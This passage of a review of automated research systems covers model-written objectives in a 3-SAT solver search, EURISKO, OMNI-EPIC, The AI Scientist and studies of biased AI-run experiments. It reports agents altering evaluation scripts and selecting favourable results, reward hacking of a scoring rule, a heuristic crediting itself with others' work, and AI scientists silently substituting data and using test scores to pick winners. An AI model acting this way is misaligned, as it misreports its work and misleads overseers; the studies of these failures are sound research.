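The meta-agent is meant to handle cases where most of the objectives are faulty. After every ten rounds of planning, it reads the objectives' code, their correlations, recent results and the human-written goal. It then gives each objective a multiplier, which the system applies to that objective's weight before rescaling all the weights to add up to 1. The meta-agent also advises the objective agent on what the next objective should measure.

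Unlike the correlation formula, the meta-agent can take into account what an objective measures. By its sixth round in the merged search, it had set the multipliers of all 16 early objectives to zero and moved the weight to objectives based on the largest size a design had reached. Its advice may also have made new objectives more varied. In two searches without a meta-agent, the objectives had average correlations of 0.587 and 0.536, compared with 0.359 in the first search that had one. The searches took place at different stages of the project, so the meta-agent may not account for the whole difference.

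A multiplier cannot restore an objective whose weight is already zero, so the meta-agent could not bring back objective 4 in the hand-worked case. If it gave objectives 1 to 3 multipliers of zero, all the weights would be zero, the rule for equal weights would apply, and A would still win. The meta-agent could help D only by having the objective agent write more objectives like objective 4.

Using a meta-agent to choose between objectives also leads to a regress. The meta-agent needs a standard for what makes an objective good, and that standard can be wrong too. Another model could review the meta-agent, but it would need its own standard. Zhang and colleagues warned against using a score to rate scorers. The meta-agent gives a judgement instead of a score, but that judgement comes from the same language model that wrote the objectives.

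People supplied much of the standard in this experiment. They told the meta-agent to focus on large problems and warned it about solvers whose step counts grow moderately at small sizes and explode at large ones. The meta-agent later suppressed the early objectives because of this same fault, so this is weak evidence that it could find a fault nobody had mentioned. Its instructions also included the hint that objectives disagreeing with the others "may be misleading", which would count against a lone objective that was right.

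In the final set, a group of 23 objectives linked by correlations of at least 0.7 already held 74% of the weight, and the meta-agent's reweighting raised that share to 90%. The reweighting changed the final ranking only slightly, and nine of the top ten designs stayed in the top ten.

The agents could not change the tests, so the regress ended there. In early versions, a model also proposed the test sizes and limits. Zhang and colleagues found that it tended to propose tests that favoured the current top designs, and that an apparent improvement could come from an easier test. They also had no reliable way to tell a good set of tests from a bad one, so they chose the tests themselves.

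### Performance on new problems

After the search, Zhang and colleagues tuned the baseline's settings with 50 trials, then compared it with design 340 on newly generated planted problems. At 2,560 variables, design 340 needed a median of 654,967 steps. The baseline solved 79 of 200 problems within 25 million steps, so its median is above 25 million. Dividing 25 million by 654,967 gives the reported result that design 340 takes more than 38 times fewer steps.

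A step of the new solver may take longer to compute than a step of the old one, so, according to the paper, the same factor need not apply to running time. Some of the gain came from conventional tuning. Design 339 introduced the final change to the equations, and tuning its settings produced design 340. This tuning cut the median recorded at 1,810 variables from 691,058 steps to 95,503. Design 340's main line of descent includes four tuned designs, while the baseline had one round of tuning.

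The advantage also depends on the type of problem. On 640-variable problems with no planted solution and 4.25 clauses per variable, design 340 needed a median of 123,702 steps, while the tuned baseline needed 71,061. On easier problems of this type, with 2,560 variables and 3.8 clauses per variable, design 340 was about three times faster.

The meta-agent's goal was an efficient algorithm for large, hard 3-SAT problems in general, but the search tested designs only on planted ones. All 42 objectives used only results from those tests, so no choice of weights could have revealed that a design would do worse on another type of problem.

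### Comparison with a fixed objective

Zhang and colleagues also ran searches that used objective 0 throughout, which they call the fixed expert objective, and one search that used the consensus without a meta-agent. The table gives the largest size any design reached in each search.

| Search | Largest size reached |
|---|---|
| Fixed expert objective, first run | 2,560 |
| Fixed expert objective, second run | 640 |
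| Full consensus, original search | 1,810 |
| Full consensus, additional run | 1,280 |
| Consensus without the meta-agent | 905 |

The fixed objective also produced the fastest solver, design 89. The next table compares design 89 with designs 340 and 353 on new problems. Design 353 led the consensus ranking after the meta-agent's adjustment. The figures are median steps in thousands, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

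| Solver | 1,810 variables | 2,560 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Design 89, fixed objective | 68 (61–78) | 497 (327–665) |
| Design 340, consensus | 125 (106–142) | 655 (433–868) |
| Design 353, consensus | 113 (85–140) | 656 (536–807) |

The later tests gave medians for designs 340 and 353 at 2,560 variables, a size that no design had reached in the original search. Design 89 was clearly faster at 1,810 variables, but the intervals overlapped at 2,560. At 3,620 variables, none of the three solved half of the problems, and the order reversed, with design 89 solving 22.3%, design 353 solving 25.7% and design 340 solving 27.4%. The choice of the best solver therefore depends on the problem size used for the comparison.

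These intervals describe uncertainty about each finished solver, not about what another search would find. The two runs with the fixed objective had the same configuration, but one reached four times the size of the other, a difference of four steps on the ladder of test sizes (640, 905, 1,280, 1,810, 2,560). The additional consensus run finished one step above the run without the meta-agent. A difference that small could easily come from chance, so the comparison does not establish that the meta-agent helped.

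The original consensus search is also hard to compare with the others because it combined designs from several searches, whereas each long comparison run had 150 proposals from the language model and 16 tuned variants. Even runs with equal numbers of designs could use different amounts of computing, because designs that advanced to larger problems took more computing to test.

There are too few runs to tell which method reaches larger sizes on average or which is more consistent. An evolving set of objectives was not necessary for finding a strong solver, since one run with a fixed objective found the fastest solver. The results don't show how well model-written objectives would do without human guidance, because the consensus searches had access to the expert objective and built on it.

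### Why the expert objective overrated design 247

Zhang and colleagues make a more specific case for the consensus, based on how the two methods ranked designs in the original archive. The expert objective placed design 247 second and design 340 sixth. The system had tested design 247 only up to 320 variables, while design 340 had reached 1,810.

The expert objective fits a power law and an exponential to a design's step counts, then uses each curve to predict the count at 2,000 variables. It blends the two predictions according to how well each curve fits. The blend can greatly change the result. Suppose a solver takes 700 steps at 80 variables and 5,600 at 320. If its steps follow a power law, they grow eightfold each time the number of variables quadruples, and the prediction for 2,000 variables is 87,500 steps. If they grow exponentially, they double with every 80 extra variables, and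 the prediction is about 12 billion.

For design 247, the power law fitted the small sizes almost perfectly (R² = 0.9985). The blend therefore gave almost no weight to the exponential prediction, and design 247 received an excellent score for sizes at which it had no results. But the consensus ranked it 172nd, because many of the other objectives rewarded sizes that a design had reached.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a vulnerability to reward hacking. It shows that a design can earn a leading score without evidence from large problems, but not how design 247 would have performed on them. Despite the flaw, the first fixed-objective run found design 89. The consensus ranking still drew heavily on the expert objective, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.961 across the archive.

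### What happened with fewer restrictions

Each agent in these searches had a fixed role that limited what it could change. The designer could rewrite a solver's equations but not the program that tested them. The objective agent could change how the system scored test results but not the results themselves.

Zhang and colleagues adopted this structure after preliminary runs with fewer restrictions went wrong. They report in general terms that the agents drifted from the original goal, altered the scripts that evaluated their work, and selected favourable results. A consensus of objectives offers little protection against these failures. If an agent changes the evaluation script, every objective is calculated from the same false results, and the rankings may agree closely while all of them are wrong. Selective reporting has a similar effect, because an objective cannot account for a failed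 test missing from its data.

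## Models that choose the research problem

In the 3-SAT searches, people decided that a faster solver was worth looking for, and the models wrote solvers and objectives for that purpose. Other systems let a program or a model choose the problem too, with varying amounts of freedom:

- With a given problem, people state the question and the system looks for an answer. AlphaEvolve, SAGA and the 3-SAT searches work this way.
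- With a given field, people name a subject or a broad theme, and the system picks a question within it.
- With an open choice, the system picks the field as well as the question. The remaining limits are mostly practical, such as which software it can run.

A system that chooses questions also needs a proxy for how much each question is worth.

### AM and EURISKO

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built AM (Automated Mathematician), which began with concepts from elementary set theory and made new ones by altering short programs. For example, a program that checks whether two lists have the same length represents the equality of two numbers. Lenat wrote 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to guide the search. Some directed AM towards promising topics and experiments, and others rated its discoveries for usefulness and "interestingness", as Lenat and Brown explain in *Why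 AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). People therefore gave AM a field, and it chose its own questions using a standard Lenat had written. AM could not write the new heuristics it needed when it reached new areas of mathematics.

Lenat designed a second program, EURISKO, to remove that limit. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), the program stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so a heuristic could examine and rewrite other heuristics. Concepts had ratings between 0 and 1,000, called Worth, which changed with experience. In a spaceship war game, for instance, the energy gun's Worth fell from 500 to 100 as simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to it.

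EURISKO kept separate lists of tasks for topics such as number theory, games and the physics of electronic devices. A user could select a topic, but the program might still work on a highly rated task from another topic. This gave EURISKO a more open choice of problems than AM had, although people had supplied the initial topics.

EURISKO had its best-known success in the war game. Players design a fleet on a fixed budget under more than 100 pages of rules, and EURISKO's fleets won the national tournaments of 1981 and 1982. After each simulated battle, the program compared the two fleets and turned the differences into new design heuristics. Many of its discoveries were loopholes. Under one rule, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and had no effect.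 Lenat didn't object, because the goal was to win the tournament. If the goal had been to learn about real naval design, the same ships would have been reward hacking.

The ratings inside EURISKO could have loopholes too. The program recorded which heuristic had created each concept, and heuristics could alter what the program stored. In an often-told story, one heuristic reached a very high Worth by adding its own name to the records of other heuristics' valuable discoveries. Such a heuristic would receive more computing time without finding anything. This could not have happened in AM, because no heuristic could change another.

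Lenat also helped make the choices. After about every 12 hours of computing on the game, he removed heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first tournament win and EURISKO 40%. In mathematics, EURISKO produced a thousand new concepts in about 500 hours of running. It rated 200 of them as interesting, and Lenat agreed after inspecting them, but none was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

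### Using a language model to judge what is interesting

Lenat had to put his sense of what was interesting into explicit rules. *OMNI* ("Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness", 2023) proposes asking a language model instead. It argues that nobody has defined interestingness precisely, but that a model trained on a large amount of human writing has absorbed much of what people mean by it.

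*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to a simulated robot that learns an ever-growing set of tasks. Each round works as follows.

1. The system picks a task at random from an archive and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including some that the robot failed to learn.
2. A language model reads these and describes a new task that should be both interesting and learnable, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments.
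3. A model writes code for the simulated world, for the reward from which the robot learns, and for a separate test of success.
4. A model compares the new task with similar ones in the archive and discards it if it adds nothing interesting.
5. The robot trains on the task. If it fails, a model revises the task, for example by making it easier. The archive keeps both the tasks that the robot learned and those it never managed.

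The models therefore choose the problem and write the objective. For the task "run forward", the reward might depend on speed and smooth leg movements, while the success test checks only whether the robot has passed a certain point. Faldor and colleagues consider the success test less vulnerable to reward hacking because the robot does not learn from it. The test can still be wrong. In a study with 50 participants, people's assessments agreed with it 72.7% of the time.

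Faldor and colleagues tested whether the judgments of interest mattered by removing them from one version of the system and removing the archive from another. The full system produced significantly more varied tasks in runs that skipped the robot's training and assumed it would succeed at every task. With training, the full system also did better on a measure of progress that counts the new tasks the robot can solve and a language model rates as interesting. But this measure favours a system that has already filtered its tasks by the same kind of judgment. The result on variety is better evidence, although varied tasks may still be dull, and neither measure includes people's ratings of interest.

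OMNI-EPIC aims to let a model choose its tasks freely, since a model that can write any program could in principle create any task that a computer can simulate. In the experiments, though, people had set the field by having the model write tasks for one physics simulator and mostly for one robot, which had six possible actions.

### How The AI Scientist finds its ideas

The AI Scientist applies a similar method to research ideas in machine learning. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., *Nature*, March 2026) describes a four-phase pipeline in which language models propose an idea, write and run the code for the experiments, write the paper, and review it. All the experiments run on computers, so the pipeline can go from an idea to a finished paper without laboratory work.

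In one of its two modes, people supply a code template, a working program for a simple experiment such as training a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. A model then proposes batches of ideas that vary or extend those already in an archive. Each idea has a title, a hypothesis and an experimental plan, and the model scores it from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The model is prompted to act as an ambitious doctoral student who wants to publish a significant paper.

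The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, for work that resembles the idea. It can search up to ten times, refining its queries each time, and discards ideas that are too close to existing papers. A promising idea from the archive goes on to the experiments.

The three scores are proxies, and the system assigns them to its own ideas before running any experiments. Overrated ideas can shape later ones, as overrated programs can in an evolutionary search. The literature search adds information from outside the model, but it can miss relevant papers, and an idea that differs from every published paper can still be worthless. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, cites an independent evaluation that found The AI Scientist's literature review weak. Lu and colleagues themselves list naive and underdeveloped ideas among the system's common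 failures.

The other mode has no code template. A model searches the literature for gaps and writes proposals that resemble a paper's abstract, each with a problem, a new method and an expected result. Sakana AI, the company that led the project, describes the input as "a broad research direction". For a trial at a scientific workshop, people gave the system the workshop's theme, which was the limitations of deep learning, including failed attempts to improve it. Both modes therefore work within a given field, but the theme leaves the model far more choice than a template does.

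People also picked the most promising outputs at each stage and submitted three papers, one of which scored well enough for acceptance. They checked that each idea fitted the theme, that the code implemented it correctly, and that the formatting was right. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers along with others, at a greater total cost. This is a fair defence of the claim that the system wrote the papers by itself, but the trial cannot show how often an unfiltered idea leads to an acceptable paper.

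### Agents that formulate their own questions

Ko Fujimura's study avoids that kind of filtering. It separates three decisions that people often combine. A person set the research area in one or two sentences, an agent formulated the question, and Fujimura reported every run instead of selecting which results to include.

The research agent was OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, working through a general coding tool. In the final version, its instructions told it to find a question like this:

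1. Write down the first three questions that come to mind, and score them no higher than 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness.
2. List at least six technologies from computer science that became possible around 2024 or later. Look for other fields in which they remove an obstacle, and write at least twelve more questions.
3. Check each question against six requirements. For instance, the answer must not follow from definitions, the study must really need the new technology, and public data must exist to check any judgments an AI makes.
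4. Look for earlier work on the best five questions, try out the best three briefly, and score every candidate from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.
5. Send the best five, without their scores, to a different model for criticism.
6. Choose the question with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

The agent also scored feasibility and how well it could verify the answer, but these scores did not count towards the total. If a question scored 2 or less for feasibility, the agent had to narrow it and score it again.

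Fujimura arrived at this procedure over 13 development runs, changing the instructions between them. The table shows how the instructions about the area and the agent's questions changed in five of those runs.

| Run | Research model | Area in the instructions | Candidate questions | Chosen study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gpt-6-sol | None | 2 of 2 on mathematics | A version of the birthday problem in probability |
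| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science, with "AI-era problems" welcome | 9 of 16 on AI or its tools | Unnoticed errors in the editing tools of coding agents |
| 6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science, for readers who are future research agents | 16 of 19 on AI behaviour or research practice | Whether AI agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
| 10 | gpt-6.1-sol | Computer science, for researchers and practitioners | 9 of 15 on computer systems | Savings from storing intermediate results |
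| 11 | gpt-6.1-sol | Any field, with a hint about societal problems and open data | 14 of 15 on societal problems | Monitoring of PFAS chemicals in drinking water |

Runs 10 and 11 are the most informative pair because they used the same model and environment. Questions about societal problems rose from none in run 10 to 14 of 15 in run 11. The hint may not explain the whole change, because the new instructions also removed the restriction to computer science, named different readers and told the agent not to base its topics on the limits of its own computing resources. Fujimura presents the development runs as observations, not as controlled comparisons.

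For the final five runs, Fujimura kept the instructions fixed and combined the hint about societal problems with the search for new technologies. The agents wrote 77 candidate questions in nine fields, all about society or the environment. They chose to study changes in tree cover, the chance that several places exceed a temperature threshold together, crop diversity in Switzerland, and two questions about wetlands. Each run produced a revised paper without research advice from a person.

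The preregistered plan excluded the first of these runs, a pilot. After seeing three later results, Fujimura decided to count the pilot and made one fewer run at the end, which the paper reports as a deviation. This deviation matters less for the claim that agents can complete such studies than it would for an estimate of how often they succeed.

A model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed each first draft. It had access to the records and code, re-ran the analyses, and reproduced the reported numbers every time. Most of its main criticisms concerned interpretation. In one wetland study, the agent tested whether numerical summaries of satellite images helped match wetlands that flood in similar ways. Shuffled summaries, which should carry no useful information, changed the result about as much as the real ones, but the draft's abstract still presented an improvement.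 After the review, the agent wrote that it had not established an improvement.

Using a different model family for the review may reduce the risk that the author and reviewer share blind spots. Fujimura did not compare reviewers from the same family with reviewers from a different one to test this. Two other models read the final papers and gave the research questions average ratings of 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they judged that the study's design made the main answer partly predictable. No person has yet rated the papers in a formal evaluation.

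### Who chooses when a person writes one sentence?

Fujimura's agent chose the problem, by the definition used earlier, because its choice took effect without anyone's approval. But the development runs suggest that the person who wrote the sentence specifying the research area had already decided most of what the question could be about. Fujimura accepts this and argues that when an AI chooses the question, a human still chooses the area, but that choice is small and explicit.

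People also influenced the choice in ways they probably didn't intend. Seven of the 15 questions in run 10 concerned compression, storage or the reuse of stored data, and the instructions had limited the run's storage and computing time. Fujimura suspects that the agent took its topics from these limits. Someone who names an area and then reads the agent's question could therefore overestimate how much of it was the agent's idea.

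The procedure adds another human standard, because a person decided that impact and novelty should count towards the total and that feasibility should not, much as Lenat decided what would count as interesting in AM. The agent's judgment in applying that standard affected the outcome, since a different model might have scored the same questions differently. The models also proposed different kinds of questions under nearly the same Japanese instructions. 14 of 15 questions from Claude Opus 5.5 used Japanese institutions and data, while none of gpt-6.1-sol's did.

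The supply of public data further narrowed the agent's choice of question. Four of the five final studies used the same kind of satellite summaries, although the instructions forbade the agent from reading earlier runs. In one run, the agent dropped its second-highest-scoring question, whether sound-separation software can preserve faint bird calls, because it could not obtain the software. An agent that needs open data and new technology keeps returning to the few sources that offer both, so a person who sets the research area can predict the kind of question better than the instructions suggest.

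The study offers little evidence about how an agent chooses a research problem when no area is given. Only the first development run had no stated area, and it also lacked a procedure for selecting questions. The agent wrote down two candidates, chose one, and finished in about 12 minutes, though it was allowed three hours. Fujimura has not tried the later procedure without any hint about the area.

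### Do good ideas survive the experiment?

Fujimura's agent and The AI Scientist both score ideas before carrying them out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well human experts' early judgments of ideas hold up. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from people. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), that system generated 4,000 initial ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

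In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, 19 from people and 24 from the model. Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics and did not reveal their source. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. They could change experimental details, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives their average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

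| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four qualities beforehand and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more on every quality. When each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, the human ideas' final scores are significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and the overall rating, but several reviews concern the same project and so aren't independent. When the reviews are averaged for each idea, none of the final differences is significant. The study therefore supports the claim that experts overrated the model's ideas more than the human ones, but it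 doesn't establish that the model's ideas were worse.

The reviewers' comments suggest that the drop occurred because the experiments exposed weak results, missing comparisons and high computing requirements. Before the experiments, reviewers had often assumed that a method would work. Changes made during the work explain little of the drop. The researchers replaced human evaluation with automatic evaluation in six of the model's ideas to save time and money, but removing those six ideas left the conclusions unchanged.

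Selection may also have contributed, although the study did not test this. A tournament among thousands of ideas favours those that look good on paper, and the features that helped them win may also have impressed the experts. The human ideas did not go through selection on that scale.

The early ratings of individual ideas also correlated only weakly with the later ratings in most cases, and the correlation was moderately negative for excitement ratings of the model's ideas. This is a reason to distrust the interestingness scores a system assigns before an experiment, although the raters here were people, and a model's scores might be better or worse.

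The result comes from one older model and from ideas about how to prompt language models, a topic Si and colleagues chose because researchers could test such ideas within three months. Later papers have not settled whether the gap persists. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* repeats the 2025 figures and treats using experimental outcomes to improve ideas as an open problem. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the range of ideas models produce with the range in human papers, but does not carry the ideas out. Fujimura's agents investigated their questions, but nobody rated the same questions before and after the investigation, and there were no human questions for comparison.

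Si and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to train a model to predict how well an idea will work, then use its predictions to rank ideas or to train the system that generates them. This would take little work per idea, but the prediction would be another proxy that a search could exploit. The other is to run the experiments and use their results to revise the ideas, as AlphaEvolve does with programs. At 103 hours of expert work per idea, that would take too long for a large search. Fujimura's agents needed 6.5 to 11.7 active hours to produce a first draft from scratch, so agents that run their own experiments could make it much faster.

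## Models that design and select their own experiments

An agent that runs its own experiments usually chooses the datasets, the metrics, the baselines (existing methods used for comparison) and when to stop. These choices set the standard that its hypothesis must meet. Suppose an agent has a new way to train image classifiers. It can compare the new method with a standard one on two datasets, and it can choose whether to tune the standard method's settings first.

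| Method | Accuracy on dataset 1 | Accuracy on dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 84% | 71% |
| Standard method, untuned | 81% | 70% |
| Standard method, tuned | 85% | 74% |

All six numbers are correct. If the agent uses only dataset 1 and leaves the standard method untuned, it will report an improvement of 3 percentage points. The new method scores 1 point below the tuned version on dataset 1 and 3 points below it on dataset 2, but an agent that stops at the first favourable comparison won't discover this. With AlphaEvolve, people decide which comparisons to run when they write the scorer.

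### The experiment stage of The AI Scientist

In the template-free mode of The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues describe, the experiments go through four stages.

| Stage | Work | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build a first prototype | a basic version runs |
| 2 | Tune the settings | training has levelled off and the code runs on at least two datasets |
| 3 | Carry out the main research plan | the computing budget runs out |
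| 4 | Run ablations, which remove or change one part at a time to see what it contributes | the computing budget runs out |

Each stage grows a tree in which every node is one version of the experiment's code.

1. Claude Sonnet 4 writes a plan and the code for a node, and the system runs the code for up to an hour.
2. If the code crashes, the system records the error and marks the node as buggy.
3. If the code works, the system plots the results and a vision model, GPT-4o, examines the plots. A missing legend or a misleading graph also makes the node buggy.
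4. The system picks several nodes to extend. With a set probability it takes a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise GPT-4o chooses among the working nodes, considering their metrics, the course of training and the quality of the plots.
5. When the stage ends, a language-model evaluator compares the nodes at the tips of the tree and picks one as the starting point for the next stage.

None of the stopping rules requires enough evidence to decide whether the hypothesis is true. The second stage needs two datasets, but the system can choose them. Its prompt lists ten example datasets from the Hugging Face repository, and the system can search there for others.

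Lu and colleagues illustrate one run with the hypothesis that slowing down part of a network's learning would stop it from relying on misleading shortcuts. To test this, the system built its own dataset of handwritten digits with a colour bias. At later nodes in its search, the system added two more datasets, balanced the colour and digit groups in both the training and test data, and replaced uneven splits. These changes had technical reasons, such as avoiding empty groups, but they also altered the test while the system was searching for good results.

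The system can rerun an experiment with different random seeds, which control the chance elements of training, and report the mean and spread of the results. Lu and colleagues found that an automated reviewer gave papers higher scores when the tree had more nodes. A larger tree may lead to better research, but it also gives the system more chances to find a result that only looks good, and the reviewer's scores cannot distinguish between the two.

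### How selection inflates a result

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effect in any of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Neighbouring nodes in a tree share code and data, so their comparisons are not independent. The chance would usually be lower for them, though still above 5%.

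Dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons corrects for this. With 20 comparisons the threshold becomes 0.0025, and the chance of a false positive falls back to about 5%. But the correction only works if the count includes every comparison the system tried, even those it abandoned.

Selecting the best-scoring variant of a method also inflates its score. Suppose 30 variants all have a true accuracy of 80%, and chance makes their measured accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The highest of 30 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will appear to reach about 82%.

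*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for cases in which some variants really are better. If a system tests K candidates and picks the one with the highest measured gain, that gain exceeds the true gain by an average of

(1 − h²) × σ × κ + c.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, and c is the average error that all the candidates share. If real differences and chance each have a standard deviation of 1 point, then σ is 1.41 and h² is 0.5. With 30 candidates and no shared error, the winner appears 2.9 points better than average, but about 1.4 points of that are real and the rest is due to chance.

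The same thing happens when a system tests one change at a time and keeps it if the score rises. If a change lowers true accuracy by 1 point and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the change will seem to help about 16% of the time. In those cases the measured effect is 1.53 points too high on average, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about half a point.

### What a fresh test set repairs

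A fresh test set is data that the system has not used for training, tuning or selection. If the system picks the winner first and then tests it once on this set, the inflation disappears, and the winner among the 30 equal variants will score 80% on average. If the system uses the new data to pick the winner, the winner's score on those data will be too high again.

*MAGNET* (2026) describes a research loop that uses one evaluation set to analyse errors, select models and decide when to stop. The paper recommends keeping a separate set for the final report. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) uses a different safeguard. After the search, its system reruns the best configuration with new random seeds and checks that the gain exceeds the measured noise by a fixed margin. This can expose a lucky training run but, if the test data stay the same, not a configuration that happens to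 suit those data.

A fresh test set doesn't correct a weak baseline, a poorly chosen metric, or a dataset that fails to measure the ability in question. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites models that got top scores on chest X-ray questions without receiving the images, probably because the wording of the questions contained clues. New questions written the same way would probably contain the same clues.

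### A hundred analyses of the same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied what agents do when they analyse an existing survey and have no fresh data. They gave each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of four datasets and a question, such as whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Agents working on the same question differed only in a short paragraph that assigned them a belief about the answer. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 for its report.

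On immigration, agents with opposing beliefs reported effects that differed by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.028 between human research teams with opposing views. A gap of 0.008 remained when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real link between immigration and attitudes. The two groups of agents got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and the final choice of a model widened the gap.

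These choices were hard to criticise individually. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of 160 analyses, and a majority of the human experts agreed on 31 of the 40 they checked. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the 99 alternatives. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so anyone could repeat the process many times.

Miao and colleagues propose reporting an m-value, the probability that another analysis path would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents carry out and record many plausible analyses. An m-value of 0.01 would mean that 1% of those analyses produced a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. The estimate depends on which analyses the agents consider plausible, so a bias they all share would affect it.

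Newer agents seem harder to steer with a persona. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), an agent with a pro-immigration persona tried six analyses, got six negative estimates and did not search for a positive one. But agents in the study still tried several analyses and tended to select the more significant ones.

People can also ask for a favourable result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help a company compare versions of its products. It reports that experimenters wanted positive results and that agents sometimes recommended removing data from unfavourable days.

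Preregistration, fixing the analysis plan before collecting data, is the traditional protection against p-hacking. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that preregistration does not protect studies whose data come from a language model, and proposes registering the analysis for the next model instead.

### Four pitfalls in two AI scientist systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how two AI scientist systems make these choices. The systems were Agent Laboratory, an open-source research pipeline, and The AI Scientist v2, the open-source version of the template-free system, with OpenAI's o3-mini writing the code. The researchers used an artificial task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes, to control the difficulty and the errors in the data.

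In the first test, each system received a list of 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty and was asked for 1,000 research plans. When the prompt included the best known accuracy for each dataset, 47.1% of The AI Scientist v2's choices were easy datasets. Without those figures, the share was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected from an even choice. Agent Laboratory did not favour easy datasets, but 82.4% of the plans in which it chose datasets used the first four on the list. Whoever wrote the list would therefore have unintentionally influenced which datasets set the standard.

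The second test looked for data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training or tuning. Luo and colleagues mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test data, so a method without leakage should not score much above 80% or 70%. Neither system showed this kind of leakage in its 20 runs. But in five runs The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the supplied data or made its own, and it reported accuracies of 80.3%, 97.5% and, in three runs, 100%. Its papers sometimes didn't disclose the change of data. Agent Laboratory made similar undisclosed substitutions in two runs. An accuracy of 100% may be correct for data the system made itself, but it doesn't measure performance on the assigned task.

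For the third test, the researchers supplied two equally valid metrics and arranged the errors so that one gave a lower score. They ran each system 40 times to see whether it would report only the metric with the higher score. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the metrics. When one particular metric came first, it reported only that one in all 20 runs, whether or not its score was the higher of the two. The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 runs and only one in two runs. In the other 16, it reported neither and used different measures. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of intentional misuse, but many of the choices had no explanation.

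The fourth test showed the clearest bias. For each of 20 projects, the researchers ranked five candidate experiments by their results on the training data and on the validation data, which is meant for choosing between candidates. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst score, and asked each system's evaluator to choose again. An evaluator that ignored test scores would have made the same choices. The table shows how often the evaluators picked the best and worst candidates in 200 trials.

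| Candidate, by training and validation results | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

An evaluator might reasonably avoid a candidate with high training scores and low test scores, since this pattern usually means the method won't work on new data. But once the evaluator uses test scores to choose, the winner's test score is inflated for the reasons given above. Developers could prevent this by withholding the test results until the system has chosen.

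Human researchers make such mistakes too. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* cites Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey of 294 papers in 17 fields, in which correcting for leakage removed the apparent advantage of complex models over simpler ones. Luo and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks, so their study can't show whether the two systems did worse than people would.

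### Finding errors from the paper, the logs and the code

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a reviewer could detect the four pitfalls. For each pitfall, they assembled 100 projects with it and 100 without it, inserting it by hand where too few cases had occurred naturally. The reviewer, a language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

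| Measure, averaged over the four pitfalls | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects detected | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

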